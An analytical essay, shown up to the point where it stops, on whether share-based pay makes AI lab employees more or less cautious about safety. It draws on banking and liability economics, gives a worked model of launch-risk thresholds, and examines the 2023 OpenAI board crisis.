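# Would owning shares in an AI lab make its employees more cautious? The argument, and the evidence from banking, nuclear power and aviation

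## How AI labs pay staff in shares, and the two claims about caution

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. All three pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to receive them. Technology start-ups have done this for decades because it saves cash, helps with recruiting and gives employees a reason to want the company to succeed.

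At an AI lab, some of those employees also judge whether a new model is safe to train or release. People who worry about the risks of AI disagree about whether a large shareholding makes these employees more cautious. Some argue that someone who would lose a fortune if the company caused a disaster will take more care to prevent one. Others argue that the same person loses money whenever the company slows down, and so will hesitate to ask for a slowdown. Because the labs are young, most of the usable evidence comes from older industries such as banking, nuclear power and aviation.

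### Grants, vesting and the right to sell

An employee's equity begins as a grant, which is the company's promise to hand over shares in stages. A common form is the stock option, a right to buy a share at a fixed "exercise price". A promised share or option "vests" when it becomes the employee's own, and employees who leave early normally forfeit whatever has not vested. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, received 14 million options as a hiring grant in 2024, with an exercise price of $1.30, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three. By the end of 2025 about 42 per cent had vested. Anthropic sold stock to the public in November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price each of Rao's options was worth $81.70 on paper, and the whole original grant was worth more than $1.1 billion.

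If the share price ends up below an option's exercise price, the holder lets the option lapse. Someone who receives an option today, at today's price, therefore gains from any later rise but does no worse from a total collapse than from a small, lasting fall. Rao's options, with an exercise price of $1.30 and a share price of $83, behave almost exactly like ordinary shares. So two colleagues at the same lab can have rather different incentives to be cautious, depending on the year they joined.

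The other common form is the restricted stock unit, a promise to give the employee a share for free. Most of Anthropic's units required both four years of service and the company's registration for a stock market listing to take effect, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Employees who had completed the service still received no shares from these units until the listing went ahead, which gave them a strong reason to want it.

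Staff at an unlisted company cannot sell their shares on an open market, so they wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell some of what they hold. Anthropic completed one in April 2026 for about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion in total, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Anyone who sold then received less than a third of the November price. OpenAI's staff still depend on such sales. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would not list that year.

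A listing does not let staff sell all their shares at once either. Existing holders usually accept a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time, because a rush of insider sales could sharply lower the price. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists the dates on which Anthropic's lock-up releases shares, in stages that run well into 2027. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first trading day and may sell up to another 35 per cent after the company's annual results for 2026. After that, most will have to sell through plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending the wait to 60 days for many employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

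Banks and their regulators have their own tools for dealing with employees who profit early from risks that go wrong later. Deferral means paying part of a bonus years after the employee earned it. Malus lets the employer cancel deferred pay that has not yet been paid out, for example because loans that looked sound have gone bad. Clawback lets the employer take back pay that the employee has already received.

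These devices all operate under limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose their shares but owe nothing more. An employee with $5 million in shares loses the same $5 million whether the company ruins itself by doing $1 billion of damage to other people or $1 trillion.

### How much money is involved

OpenAI's share pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a workforce of roughly 4,000. The figure comes from *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times. In the Journal's inflation-adjusted comparison, OpenAI's average was about 34 times that of 18 large technology companies in the year before each went public, and more than seven times what Google disclosed for 2003.

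As a share of revenue, the gap is smaller but still large. The Journal put OpenAI's share pay at 46 per cent of its expected 2025 revenue, compared with 33 per cent at Palantir, 15 per cent at Google and 6 per cent at Facebook before they listed. It used figures that OpenAI had shown investors in the summer of 2025. The estimate still looks reasonable against revenue for the full year, which *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses* (Edwards, 2026) gave as $13.07 billion. An average of $1.5 million over 4,000 people comes to $6 billion, or 46 per cent of that revenue.

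*Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports newer figures from the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary, which recorded £168 million in share awards for 2025 and had an average headcount of 110. That is about £1.5 million per employee, or roughly $2 million, on top of an average salary of £794,000. Shares made up nearly two-thirds of the subsidiary's staff costs. The office is small and mixes researchers with sales staff, so its average is not a reliable guide to the whole company, but it does not suggest that the Journal's average was too high.

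All such averages hide the spread between a star researcher and a recruiter. They are also accounting costs, which can be a poor guide to what employees stand to lose. Anthropic booked about $3.4 billion in share-pay expense over 2025 and the first half of 2026. By the end of September 2026 the holders of its options had paper gains of $119 billion, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Spread evenly over the company's 5,300 or so employees, that would be more than $22 million each. The gains are actually spread very unevenly, and some belong to people who have left, so the figure is only a guide to the order of magnitude. For many of the holders, the shares are probably most of what they own.

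### The case that shares make people careful

An investor whose pension fund holds shares in a thousand companies loses little when one of them fails. An AI lab's employee may have nearly all their wealth in one company, and their salary and professional reputation depend on it too. Economists would expect the employee to dislike gambles that the investor would accept.

Employees also cannot easily sell their shares. Vesting takes years, the company chooses when tender offers happen, and a lock-up or a 60-day wait stops employees from selling as soon as they learn of a danger. Google also forbids its employees to hedge its stock by buying contracts that would pay them if the price fell. So an employee who notices a flaw in a model's safeguards can protect the value of their shares only by getting the flaw fixed.

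The incentive also applies to staff well below the top. If somebody skips a test, the chief executive may never hear about it, but the engineer at the next desk will, and being paid in shares gives that engineer a personal reason to object. Share pay therefore gives a company more well-informed inspectors than any regulator could place inside it.

This is a serious argument, but it holds only if three things are true. The disaster has to hurt the share price, it has to happen while the employee still holds the shares, and the employee has to have some influence over whether it happens. Each tender offer weakens the second condition by letting employees sell shares early. The first is less certain than it seems, because plenty of harm falls on people who are neither customers nor shareholders, and that harm lowers the share price only if courts, governments or buyers make the company pay for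 it.

### The case that shares keep people quiet

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, made the opposing claim in 2024. He pointed out that nearly everyone at an AI company receives a substantial part of their pay in equity, including the people who decide whether new models are safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so the staff responsible for raising safety concerns stand to lose huge sums by doing so. Scholl proposed paying these risk evaluators in cash.

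Four years of average OpenAI awards come to roughly $6 million if the employee sells none of the shares and the price stays the same. If delaying a release cut the share price by 10%, an employee who had successfully argued for the delay would lose about $600,000. The 10% is an invented figure, since nobody outside the company can say how a delay would affect the price.

Scholl's claim is compatible with the claim about care. A disaster can wipe out the same $6 million that a delay can reduce, so the holder has reason to dislike both. The two camps disagree about which loss matters more to an employee on an ordinary working day.

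Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had earlier suggested something much like Scholl's proposal, and he replied with the strongest objection he knew. An evaluator with the same financial stake as everyone else stands to lose money by saying "stop". Colleagues can see this, so they have reason to believe the warning. A sceptical manager can dismiss a warning from an evaluator on a flat salary, who loses nothing by giving it.

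Greenblatt added that if evaluators are employed on ordinary terms, their colleagues will treat them as part of the same group, but if they are on special terms, colleagues may come to see them as delegates of a rival "AI safety" tribe. He thought much depends on whether alarms fail because evaluators do not raise them or because the company and the world do not listen.

One reply objected that in a sound process, the evaluator estimates the risk as objectively as possible, and the company then does what it committed to do at that level of risk. If the company's response also depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, or how much they lost by giving the warning, the process is broken. Greenblatt agreed but did not expect the process to work in practice, and he noted that writing the commitments in advance is hard even under good conditions.

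He still sided with Scholl. Given what he understood of the actual companies, he thought they should pay risk evaluators in cash. He would have found the case for equity pretty good if the evaluators were certain to be incorruptible and wholly altruistic.

That seems right, and there is a further reason missing from the signalling argument. Paying evaluators in equity makes their warnings more believable, since a warning puts their own money at risk, but it makes their reassurances less believable because these protect the shares. Evaluators presumably clear far more models than they block, so the company gains some credibility for rare warnings but loses it on every routine approval. It also loses the warnings of people who were fairly worried, but not enough to risk $600,000.

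### Two people who had to decide

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he acknowledged that equity could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, but he admitted that some risk of distortion would remain.

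When Scholl pressed him, Carlsmith granted that the conflict was real and that it was worst among leaders, who hold the most equity and have the most influence. He noted that a great deal of money would be at stake in a decision like dropping out of the AI race. He also distinguished two problems that are often grouped together as "conflict of interest". Equity can bias what a person believes about a risk, or the person can see the risk clearly and still prefer what benefits a shareholder over what is best for the world.

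He accepted the shares anyway, at least for now. The money could go to good causes, and he thought many people who share his outlook should be glad on balance that various Anthropic employees had not refused theirs. He also gave weight to his own security, his family, and the freedom to change careers or pay for his own projects. He observed that a cash salary can also make someone reluctant to cause trouble, and that if only safety staff gave up their equity and got nothing in its place, strong researchers who care about both safety and money would tend to take other jobs.

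The point about salaries is fair, though a salary does not fall by a tenth when a release is delayed. The point about recruitment is an argument against unequal pay, and does not rule out replacing the shares with cash of equal value. Donation is the weakest of his reasons as an answer to the conflict of interest. A person who plans to give the shares away still has less to give when the price falls, and may find it easier to defend the price with a clear conscience.

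Alex Turner, a safety researcher known online as TurnTrout, faced this problem before he joined Google DeepMind. He discussed his job offer in a published dialogue, *How should TurnTrout handle his DeepMind equity situation?* Turner wanted to make "clearheaded decisions about deployment and research directions", without thinking that a socially risky course might pay him more. His first instinct was to decline the equity, but then he saw how much of the package it made up.

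So the two speakers looked for a way Turner could accept the shares without being exposed to changes in their price. He could sell his future shares now at a fixed price, but he did not know how long he would stay, and if he left early he would owe shares he had never received. He could bet against the stock, but his losses could be ruinous if it soared. He could use a "collar", which means buying the right to sell at a set price and paying for it by giving someone else the right to buy at the same price. That would lock in the value, but he would need a new collar for each new grant. He could promise any gain above the current price to charity, though this would leave a smaller conflict of interest, as the dialogue acknowledges. Then his contract arrived and referred to the company's ban on hedging, which he expected to rule out most of these schemes.

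Turner was not very worried that the shares would make him drift. Google earns money in many ways, and one researcher's daily work hardly moves its share price. His partner in the dialogue worried about the rare case in which Turner is near the "stop button" for Google's AI research and pressing it would move the price a great deal. The partner would also have trusted Turner more with that button if he had committed beforehand to having no financial stake in the stock. At OpenAI or Anthropic, that case is closer to normal because their business is AI models.

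A Google executive who works on safety told Turner that the share price was almost never a factor in normal work. The exception was public speaking, because a slip could cause a scandal that lowered the share price, but no talk could be good enough to raise it.

### Judgment, speech and what the company does

If that executive's self-report is accurate, owning shares made one person more guarded in public without changing their private judgment. Asking only whether equity "affects safety" misses this difference, which is why the debate is hard to settle as people usually conduct it.

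Turner worries that equity may change employees' judgment. This effect is the hardest to detect, because a biased person does not feel biased. The executive may be wrong about the effect on ordinary work. Scholl asks whether equity changes employees' willingness to speak. Evidence of this is easier to find, at least in principle, because people resign, sign letters, testify, or refuse to.

Whether equity changes what the company does is a separate question, close to Greenblatt's about whether anyone heeds the alarm. In early 2026 about 250 Google staff signed a petition, organised by Turner, against letting the Pentagon use Google's AI without firm limits. More than 600 signed a later letter to the chief executive, but Google still signed the deal. This is good evidence that hundreds of employees at a company that pays in stock can speak up and change very little. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*,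 Turner (2026) lists equity among the incentives that affect insiders with a say in decisions, along with friendships with colleagues and a self-image tied to the company. But he attributes part of the silence among senior figures in the field to fear of the Trump administration, so the episode is poor evidence about the effect of shares.

The effects can also oppose each other. Equity might make employees raise alarms less often but make each alarm more persuasive, and whether the company becomes more careful would then depend on which effect is larger. Paying evaluators in cash might completely remove the bias from their judgment without changing the company's conduct, because the executives who receive the evaluation still hold their shares.

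## When a shareholder gains from holding back: a worked model

A disaster and a delay both cost an employee-shareholder money. Which has the higher expected cost depends on how likely the disaster is, and a small model can show the probability at which the two are equal.

Suppose a company worth V has a new AI system ready. If it waits, it is still worth V. If it launches, it gains G with probability 1−p, and the launch ruins it with probability p. Ruin means the shares fall to zero and people outside the company suffer harm worth H. The figures are invented round numbers: V is $1 trillion, G is $0.5 trillion and H is $10 trillion.

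Take a risk-neutral shareholder, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome. Launching is worth (1−p)(V+G) on average and waiting is worth V, so this shareholder wants to launch when

p < G / (V + G)

which comes to 0.5/1.5, or 33%. Someone who also counted the harm to outsiders would launch only if the likely gain, (1−p)G, exceeded the likely loss, p(V+H). That rearranges to

p < G / (V + G + H)

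or 0.5/11.5, which is 4.3%.

When the chance of ruin is above 33%, the shareholder and the public both want the company to wait, and when it is below 4.3%, both want it to launch. Between those limits, the shareholder wants to launch but the public wants the company to wait. At a 20% chance of ruin, for example, launching raises the average value of the shares by a fifth, while outsiders lose $2 trillion on average.

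The number of shares a person owns does not change the limit on risk above which they gain from holding back. Someone who owns a fraction s of the company compares s(1−p)(V+G) with sV, and s cancels. The limit is 33% for both a founder with $10 billion in shares and an engineer with $10,000. So the prospect of losing a fortune in a disaster does not by itself make employees careful, because a larger holding increases their possible gain from a launch in the same proportion as their possible loss.

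### Why harm to outsiders drops out

H is missing from the shareholder's limit because shareholders have limited liability. Once their shares are worthless, they have nothing more to lose. Lawyers and economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed it for anyone whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million. It may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can never pay more than it has.

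Raising H tenfold to $100 trillion in the launch model cuts society's limit to 0.5% but leaves the shareholder's at 33%. Larger damages awards would not help, since a ruined company cannot pay them.

Shavell argues that a company with too little to lose makes two mistakes. It takes up dangerous activities too readily, and it then spends too little on making them safe. Launching at a 20% risk is an example of the first. For the second, suppose another round of testing would lower p by one percentage point. If the company is going to launch, that reduction is worth up to $15 billion to its shareholders, which is 1% of the $1.5 trillion they hope to own, and up to $115 billion to society. Shareholders would therefore skip the testing if it cost $20 billion, even though the benefit to society would be several times that amount.

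The choice of legal rule can narrow this second gap. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so taking proper care removes the liability. Shavell shows that this incentive can lead even a company that could not pay for the whole harm to take proper care, provided its assets are not too small. But the court has to know what proper care is, which is hard with a new technology. A company that meets the standard also owes nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so it can still launch too readily.

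None of this applies to harms that a company can survive and pay for. If a failed launch did $0.2 trillion of damage and the company paid in full and carried on, the shareholders would bear the same loss as society, and both would have the same limit, 71%. For accidents of that kind, owning shares gives employees the reason to be cautious that supporters of share ownership hope for.

At the largest AI labs, the judgment-proof problem arises mainly with catastrophes rather than ordinary lawsuits. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered whether AI companies could absorb a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thought that Alphabet and Microsoft easily could and that start-ups such as Mistral probably could not. OpenAI was a less clear case because it might have to raise the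 money from investors, who could be scared off. These companies' finances have changed a great deal since then, but H in the launch model is 500 times as large as $20 billion.

### A rival in the race

So far waiting has cost nothing. Suppose instead that a company which waits loses L to a rival. Waiting is then worth V−L, and the shareholder's limit becomes

p < (G + L) / (V + G)

If L is $0.3 trillion, the limit rises from 33% to 53%, so the shareholder now prefers to launch even if the launch is slightly more likely than not to ruin the company. If waiting would also ruin the company, so that L equals V, the limit reaches 100% and any chance of success is worth taking.

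Trout describes a more careful model, by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, that supports the same conclusion. Owners facing insolvency stand to lose the firm's future profits as well as its present assets. A firm may therefore take more care than is efficient when an accident is the main threat to its survival, but it takes less care than the judgment-proof problem alone would predict when the main threat is poor profits. In this model, the same shareholding in an AI lab is a reason for caution if the company is financially comfortable and a reason for haste if it is desperate.

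If the rival is careful, society's limit stays the same, because the $0.3 trillion goes to other shareholders. If the rival would launch something equally dangerous, holding back prevents less harm, and society's limit rises too. People at AI labs who defend racing usually have this second case in mind. The model does not test whether they are right about the rival, but it does show that their shares would give them a reason to race either way.

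### Options

An option with exercise price K is worth V−K if the company waits and V+G−K if a launch succeeds. It is worth nothing after ruin. With no rival, its holder wants to launch when

p < G / (V + G − K)

K is the exercise price, in trillions, of an option on the whole company. If K is 0.9, the holder has 0.1 to lose and 0.5 to gain, so the limit is 0.5/0.6, or 83%.

The limit depends heavily on the exercise price. Krishna Rao's low-priced options at Anthropic give a limit of 34%, against 33% for plain shares. An option granted at today's price gives a limit of 100%, because it pays nothing unless the company grows. The 100% figure is too high, since a real company that waits may still grow later and its options have some value in the meantime.

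Options do not make everyone bolder, as the economist Stephen Ross showed in 2004. Someone with $10 million of the options priced at 0.9 loses $8 million if the company's value falls by 8%, while someone with $10 million in shares loses $800,000. A nervous option holder may therefore oppose a launch that risks a modest setback. But the options give their holder no reason to care how far the price falls below 0.9, which is where a catastrophe would take it.

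### Risk aversion, and what selling does to it

Few people would stake most of what they own on a gamble just because the average outcome was good. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which assumes that every doubling of wealth brings the same increase in satisfaction, so halving someone's wealth lowers their satisfaction by as much as doubling it would raise it.

Consider an employee with $1 million outside the company and $10 million in its shares, and again no rival. Total wealth is $11 million if the company waits, $16 million if a launch succeeds and $1 million if it fails. With logarithmic utility the employee wants to launch when

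p < ln(16/11) / ln(16/1)

which is 13.5%. Now reverse the amounts, so that $10 million is outside and $1 million is in shares. Wealth is still $11 million if the company waits, but a launch now leads to either $11.5 million or $10 million. The limit becomes ln(11.5/11) / ln(11.5/10), or 32%, which is close to the figure for someone who does not mind risk at all.

This is the best argument for paying staff in shares. It depends on what fraction of a person's wealth the shares make up; the absolute size of the holding still does not matter.

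Corporate finance tends to treat managers' risk aversion as a defect. Textbooks teach that executives should ignore risks specific to their own company. *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?*, in the Review of Finance, discusses research finding that chief executives take too little risk unless their pay gives them enough incentive. Options can provide that incentive. For the risk-averse employee above, swapping the $10 million of shares for options of equal value, priced at 0.9, would raise the limit from 13.5% to 42%. A board acting for its shareholders may therefore design pay that reduces caution the public would like to keep.

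The caution also falls well short of what society needs. The limit would fall to 4.3% only if an employee with $10 million in shares had no more than about $1,300 outside the company. Future earnings also count as outside wealth, so if the same employee could expect to earn $5 million at other firms after a collapse, the limit would be about 22%. AI researchers who can move easily between labs therefore have less to lose than the value of their shares suggests, unless the disaster damages the whole industry.

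Selling shares undoes most of the effect. If the first employee sells $9 million of shares in a tender offer, then, ignoring tax, they have $10 million outside and $1 million inside. Their limit rises from 13.5% to 32%, even though they are no greedier and their view of the danger has not changed. A lock-up delays this, which is a benefit separate from protecting the share price.

### Pay that is lost in a collapse

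Inside debt is pay that works like a loan to the employer, such as an unsecured pension or deferred cash. The employee gets no more than the promised sum however well the company does, and may get little or nothing if it fails, along with its other creditors. Cambrea, Colonnello and colleagues credit the idea to Michael Jensen and William Meckling, writing in 1976, and to Edmans and Liu. Jensen and Meckling were concerned that shareholders in a company with ordinary lenders can gain from gambles whose losses fall partly on those lenders. A manager who is also a lender has a reason to refuse such gambles.

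Return to the risk-neutral employee with no rival, and add deferred cash of D to a shareholding worth S. A launch now puts both at risk but increases only the shares, so the limit is

p < 0.5S / (1.5S + D)

If D equals S, the limit falls from 33% to 20%. To reach society's 4.3%, D must be ten times S, because H is ten times V. Deferred cash works by giving the employee a private loss in proportion to the public one, so if H were a hundred times V, D would have to be a hundred times S.

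For someone with $6 million in shares, roughly four years of average awards at OpenAI, deferred cash worth ten times the stake would be $60 million. No lab is likely to pay that on top of the shares. But the limit depends only on the ratio of cash to shares, so a lab could reach the same limit by splitting the $6 million into about $550,000 of shares and $5.45 million of deferred cash, without raising the total face value.

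The drawback of such a package, as Edmans and Liu (2011) explain in *Inside Debt*, is that someone paid mainly in debt gains little when the company does well and so has less reason to work hard. They find that equal proportions of debt and equity are usually inefficient and that most managers should hold relatively more equity. Holding relatively more debt can be better if bankruptcy is likely, or if the manager's effort would raise what creditors recover from a failed firm. However, their model concerns the interests of a company's investors and doesn't include outsiders who suffer $10 trillion of harm. A government designing pay for the public's benefit would accept some loss of effort that a board would not.

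Edmans and Liu also prefer inside debt to a bonus that the manager forfeits on bankruptcy. The bonus depends only on whether the firm fails, but the value of the debt also depends on how much is left after a failure, so the manager has a reason to limit the damage. This advantage doesn't appear in the launch model because the model assumes that ruin leaves nothing.

The table adds the rival to the model for each kind of pay. Each figure is the highest probability of ruin at which the holder still wants to launch. The risk-averse rows use logarithmic utility.

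| What the person holds | No rival | Waiting loses $0.3 trillion to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, risk-neutral | 33% | 53% |
| Options priced at 0.9, risk-neutral | 83% | 100% |
| $10m in shares and $1m outside, risk-averse | 13.5% | 25% |
| $1m in shares and $10m outside, risk-averse | 32% | 52% |
| Shares plus equal deferred cash, risk-neutral | 20% | 32% |
| Shares plus ten times as much deferred cash, risk-neutral | 4.3% | 7% |

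The race roughly doubles the limit for the risk-averse employee whose wealth is concentrated in the company, the person equity was most likely to make cautious. It also makes the options worthless if the company waits, so an option holder has nothing to lose by launching.

Real deferred pay is often less like a loan than the theory requires. *Inside Debt* (Small, 2010), a post that carries Edmans and Liu's summary of their work, notes that US disclosure rules introduced in 2007 revealed large debt-like holdings among chief executives, some larger than their equity. Whether an executive would lose that money in a collapse depends on the terms. According to *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts*, special executive pensions are often unfunded and unsecured, which suits the theory. But ordinary staff pensions have some security, and executives may be able to invest other deferred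 pay in shares or withdraw it before they retire. *The Hidden Nature of Executive Retirement Pay* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2014) says nobody had checked the assumption, made by supporters of the theory, that managers remain exposed to the firm's failure after retirement.

Managers can also weaken the restraint of deferred pay when it matters most. *Abandon ship* models executives who choose how to invest their deferred pay, and predicts that in bad times they will loosen its link to the company's stock and then take more risk. Data on US public firms fit both predictions. Zhao's *Inside Debt and Managerial Risk Taking* challenges the theory itself, with a model in which debt-like pay reduces risk-taking only where changing the firm's level of risk is fairly cheap. However, Sundaram and Yermack (2005) found that chief executives with strong debt-based incentives ran their firms conservatively.

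### One employee's alarm

All these limits assume that the person makes the decision. Most employees can only object, so they have to estimate what an objection is worth.

Suppose a risk-neutral employee has $10 million in shares, no rival is in sight, and the probability of ruin is 40%. This is above the shareholder's limit, so caution is in the employee's financial interest. If the launch goes ahead, the shares are worth $9 million on average (a 60% chance of $15 million). If it is stopped, they stay at $10 million, so an alarm that stops the launch is worth $1 million to the employee. An alarm with a 1% chance of doing so is worth $10,000 in expectation.

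But raising the alarm also puts unvested shares at risk. If half the stake has not vested and managers dismiss the employee for making trouble, the employee loses roughly $5 million. Raising the alarm therefore loses money on average if it increases the chance of dismissal by more than about 0.2 percentage points, and it is hard to imagine an employee being sure that the increase would be smaller than that.

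A larger grant does not solve this. Doubling the stake doubles what a successful alarm would save, but it also doubles the unvested shares at risk, so the 0.2-point threshold does not change. Faster vesting would help more, although it would also let the employee sell sooner. Risk aversion raises the value of the alarm, but for the employee with $1 million outside the company, the 1% chance is worth about $39,000, which is still small compared with $5 million.

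The same alarm is worth about $41 billion to society, which is 1% of the $4.1 trillion that the launch would cost on average. Hardly any of this goes to the person who raises the alarm. About $40 billion goes to people outside the company, and nearly all of the remaining $1 billion goes to other shareholders, who can keep quiet and hope that somebody else speaks. The earlier argument that share pay fills a company with well-informed inspectors leaves this out. Each inspector may want the launch stopped and still expect to lose more than they gain by saying so.

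At lower risks, the employee stands to gain financially if the launch goes ahead. With a 20% chance of ruin, a successful alarm would cost the risk-neutral employee $2 million in expected gains, not counting any losses from being fired. A launch with that much risk would still be terrible for the public.

### What the model leaves out

Conscience, reputation and fear for their own lives give people more to lose from ruin than their shares. This extra loss replaces D in the formula for inside debt. Suppose a risk-neutral decision-maker would give up $10 million to avoid having helped cause the disaster. With $1 million in shares, their limit is 4.3%, the same as society's. With $10 million in shares it is 20%, and with $100 million it is 31%.

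So the size of the stake no longer cancels out once people have a conscience. A larger stake makes a risk-neutral person less careful, because the possible gain grows while the dread of causing harm stays the same. Risk aversion has the opposite effect as shares come to make up most of someone's wealth. We can't tell from the theory which effect is larger in actual people.

Conscience can also lead an employee to speak up with a 1% chance of success, or none, if they could not live with having kept quiet. Reputation is a less dependable motive. Someone who warned of a disaster that happened gets credit, but if the warning prevents the disaster, nobody sees what would have happened, and colleagues may remember only an expensive false alarm.

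The model's largest omission is probably error about p, the probability of ruin. The model assumes that everyone knows p, but at an AI lab nobody does. Someone who believes the risk is 2% when it is really 10% will launch believing the launch is justified, even if their pay exactly matches society's interests. Trout reports research showing that people either round very small probabilities down to zero or greatly exaggerate them, and he expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry full of venture-backed start-ups. Managers in older industries that have had catastrophes tend to handle such risks better.

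Pay may affect the estimate of risk as well as the decision. Joe Carlsmith distinguishes biased beliefs from selfish preferences, and the model covers only the preferences. An evaluator who thinks the risk is between 20% and 40% can settle on 20% and support the launch without lying.

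## OpenAI staff and their shares, 2023 to 2026

Among the labs that pay in shares, OpenAI has the longest public record of disputes over safety and control. In 2023 a nonprofit board ran the company, and its directors had no duty to increase profits (Time, 2024). The staff held equity in a profit-making arm under that board. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". Four days later it had given no further explanation (Fortune, 2023).

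Many of the staff were about to sell shares. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its valuation that April. The Information reported that the buyers planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. If the roughly 770 employees had sold $1 billion of stock between them, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. The offer was due to end in early December, and the buyers had not yet paid for any shares.

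Altman's dismissal put the share sale in doubt within a day, according to Business Today (2023). Thrive continued with its plans on the assumption that he would return, but a person who knew of them said his absence could jeopardise them, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. So anyone at OpenAI who hoped to sell shares had a direct financial reason to want Altman back that month.

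On the Monday, staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. At least 725 of about 770 employees (94%) signed it, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Altman returned late on Tuesday, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. The share sale also went ahead. Staff got an extra month, until 5 January, to decide whether to sell, according to HRKatha, and the deal closed in February 2024.

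### Why so many people signed

Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, argues in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that the staff naturally wanted Altman back because "they all have an interest in the for-profit". The employees who had once worked for the nonprofit had moved to the for-profit, which left few people to stand up for the nonprofit.

Staff accounts give her some support. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays a Business Insider report that few employees wanted to join Microsoft, partly because they thought it bureaucratic and partly because they might lose money by moving. Money can explain why they signed the letter only if their threat to leave was something like a bluff. A mass walkout would have destroyed the shares' value, so signers who cared only about their shares must have expected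 the board to give in first.

But employees had other good reasons to sign. The letter attacked the board's competence, and the board had done little to defend itself. Even Emmett Shear, the board's new interim chief executive, said the handling of the dismissal had "seriously damaged our trust", according to PYMNTS. Employees might also have been loyal to Altman, or afraid that the company and their work would fall apart, a risk they would have faced even if they were paid only in cash.

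Money does not easily explain what Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, did. He helped to remove Altman on the Friday, with the share sale pending, and signed the letter on the Monday. As a co-founder he presumably had a large stake on both days. He wrote that he deeply regretted his part, had never meant to harm OpenAI and wanted to reunite the company. He seems not to have foreseen the collapse, though it would also have cost him a lot of money.

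An earlier column in Fortune (2023) said its writer understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter, but gave no source. If that is right, some of the financial motive may have come from outside the company.

These motives cannot be separated in this episode because they all gave employees a reason to sign. To isolate the effect of shares, one would want to compare employees who had a lot to sell with those who had little or nothing. Only about 45 people did not sign, and some of them may have been on holiday.

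It is also a poor test of caution, because the board never told staff that a particular model was dangerous or that Altman had ignored a particular risk. Those who signed were choosing between a chief executive they knew and a board that would not explain itself, and they did not have to weigh their shares against a known hazard.

### Staff as a power in the company

The letter is better evidence about who holds power in a lab. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey of AI law, uses the episode to argue that the labs guarded against the wrong people. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared that shareholders would push for profit over safety, so they gave their boards unusual protection from shareholders. But the labs also needed scarce researchers and vast computing power, and they paid for both partly in equity.

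The chapter calls OpenAI's researchers and Microsoft "superstakeholders" because they had a shareholder's interest in profit and could also bring the company to a halt. A conventional investor could complain, sue or sell. The researchers could walk out, and Microsoft could switch off the servers, which Altman had once said would effectively paralyse the company's work. The chapter speculates that the nonprofit board, which had no shareholders to answer to, may have misjudged how the staff and Microsoft would react.

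It also argues that equity changes how much risk employees want the company to take. Staff paid only a salary prefer a stable employer, because they get nothing extra when a risk succeeds and may lose their jobs when it fails. Equity gives them a share of the gains. AI developers had little fear of layoffs anyway, because other companies were desperate to hire them.

This part of the argument is weaker, because equity can also make people more cautious when it is most of what they own, as the example with logarithmic utility showed. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff were trying to prevent a loss, as some outside investors were considering marking the shares down to zero. Their actions look much like the protective instinct that supporters of share pay predict, except that the threat to the shares came from the board responsible for OpenAI's mission.

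The staff's power didn't depend on owning shares, either. If 94% of a lab's staff were on cash salaries and threatened to leave together, the board would be in just as much trouble. Shares may have made it easier for so many people to agree. A similar threat could in principle stop a dangerous launch, and it would be far more effective than the Google staff letters of 2026, whose hundreds of signers were a small part of a huge workforce. But it would be much harder to unite staff who own shares against a launch that would raise the share price.

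### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and barred them from revealing that they had signed. Those who refused to sign, or later broke the promise, could lose vested equity.

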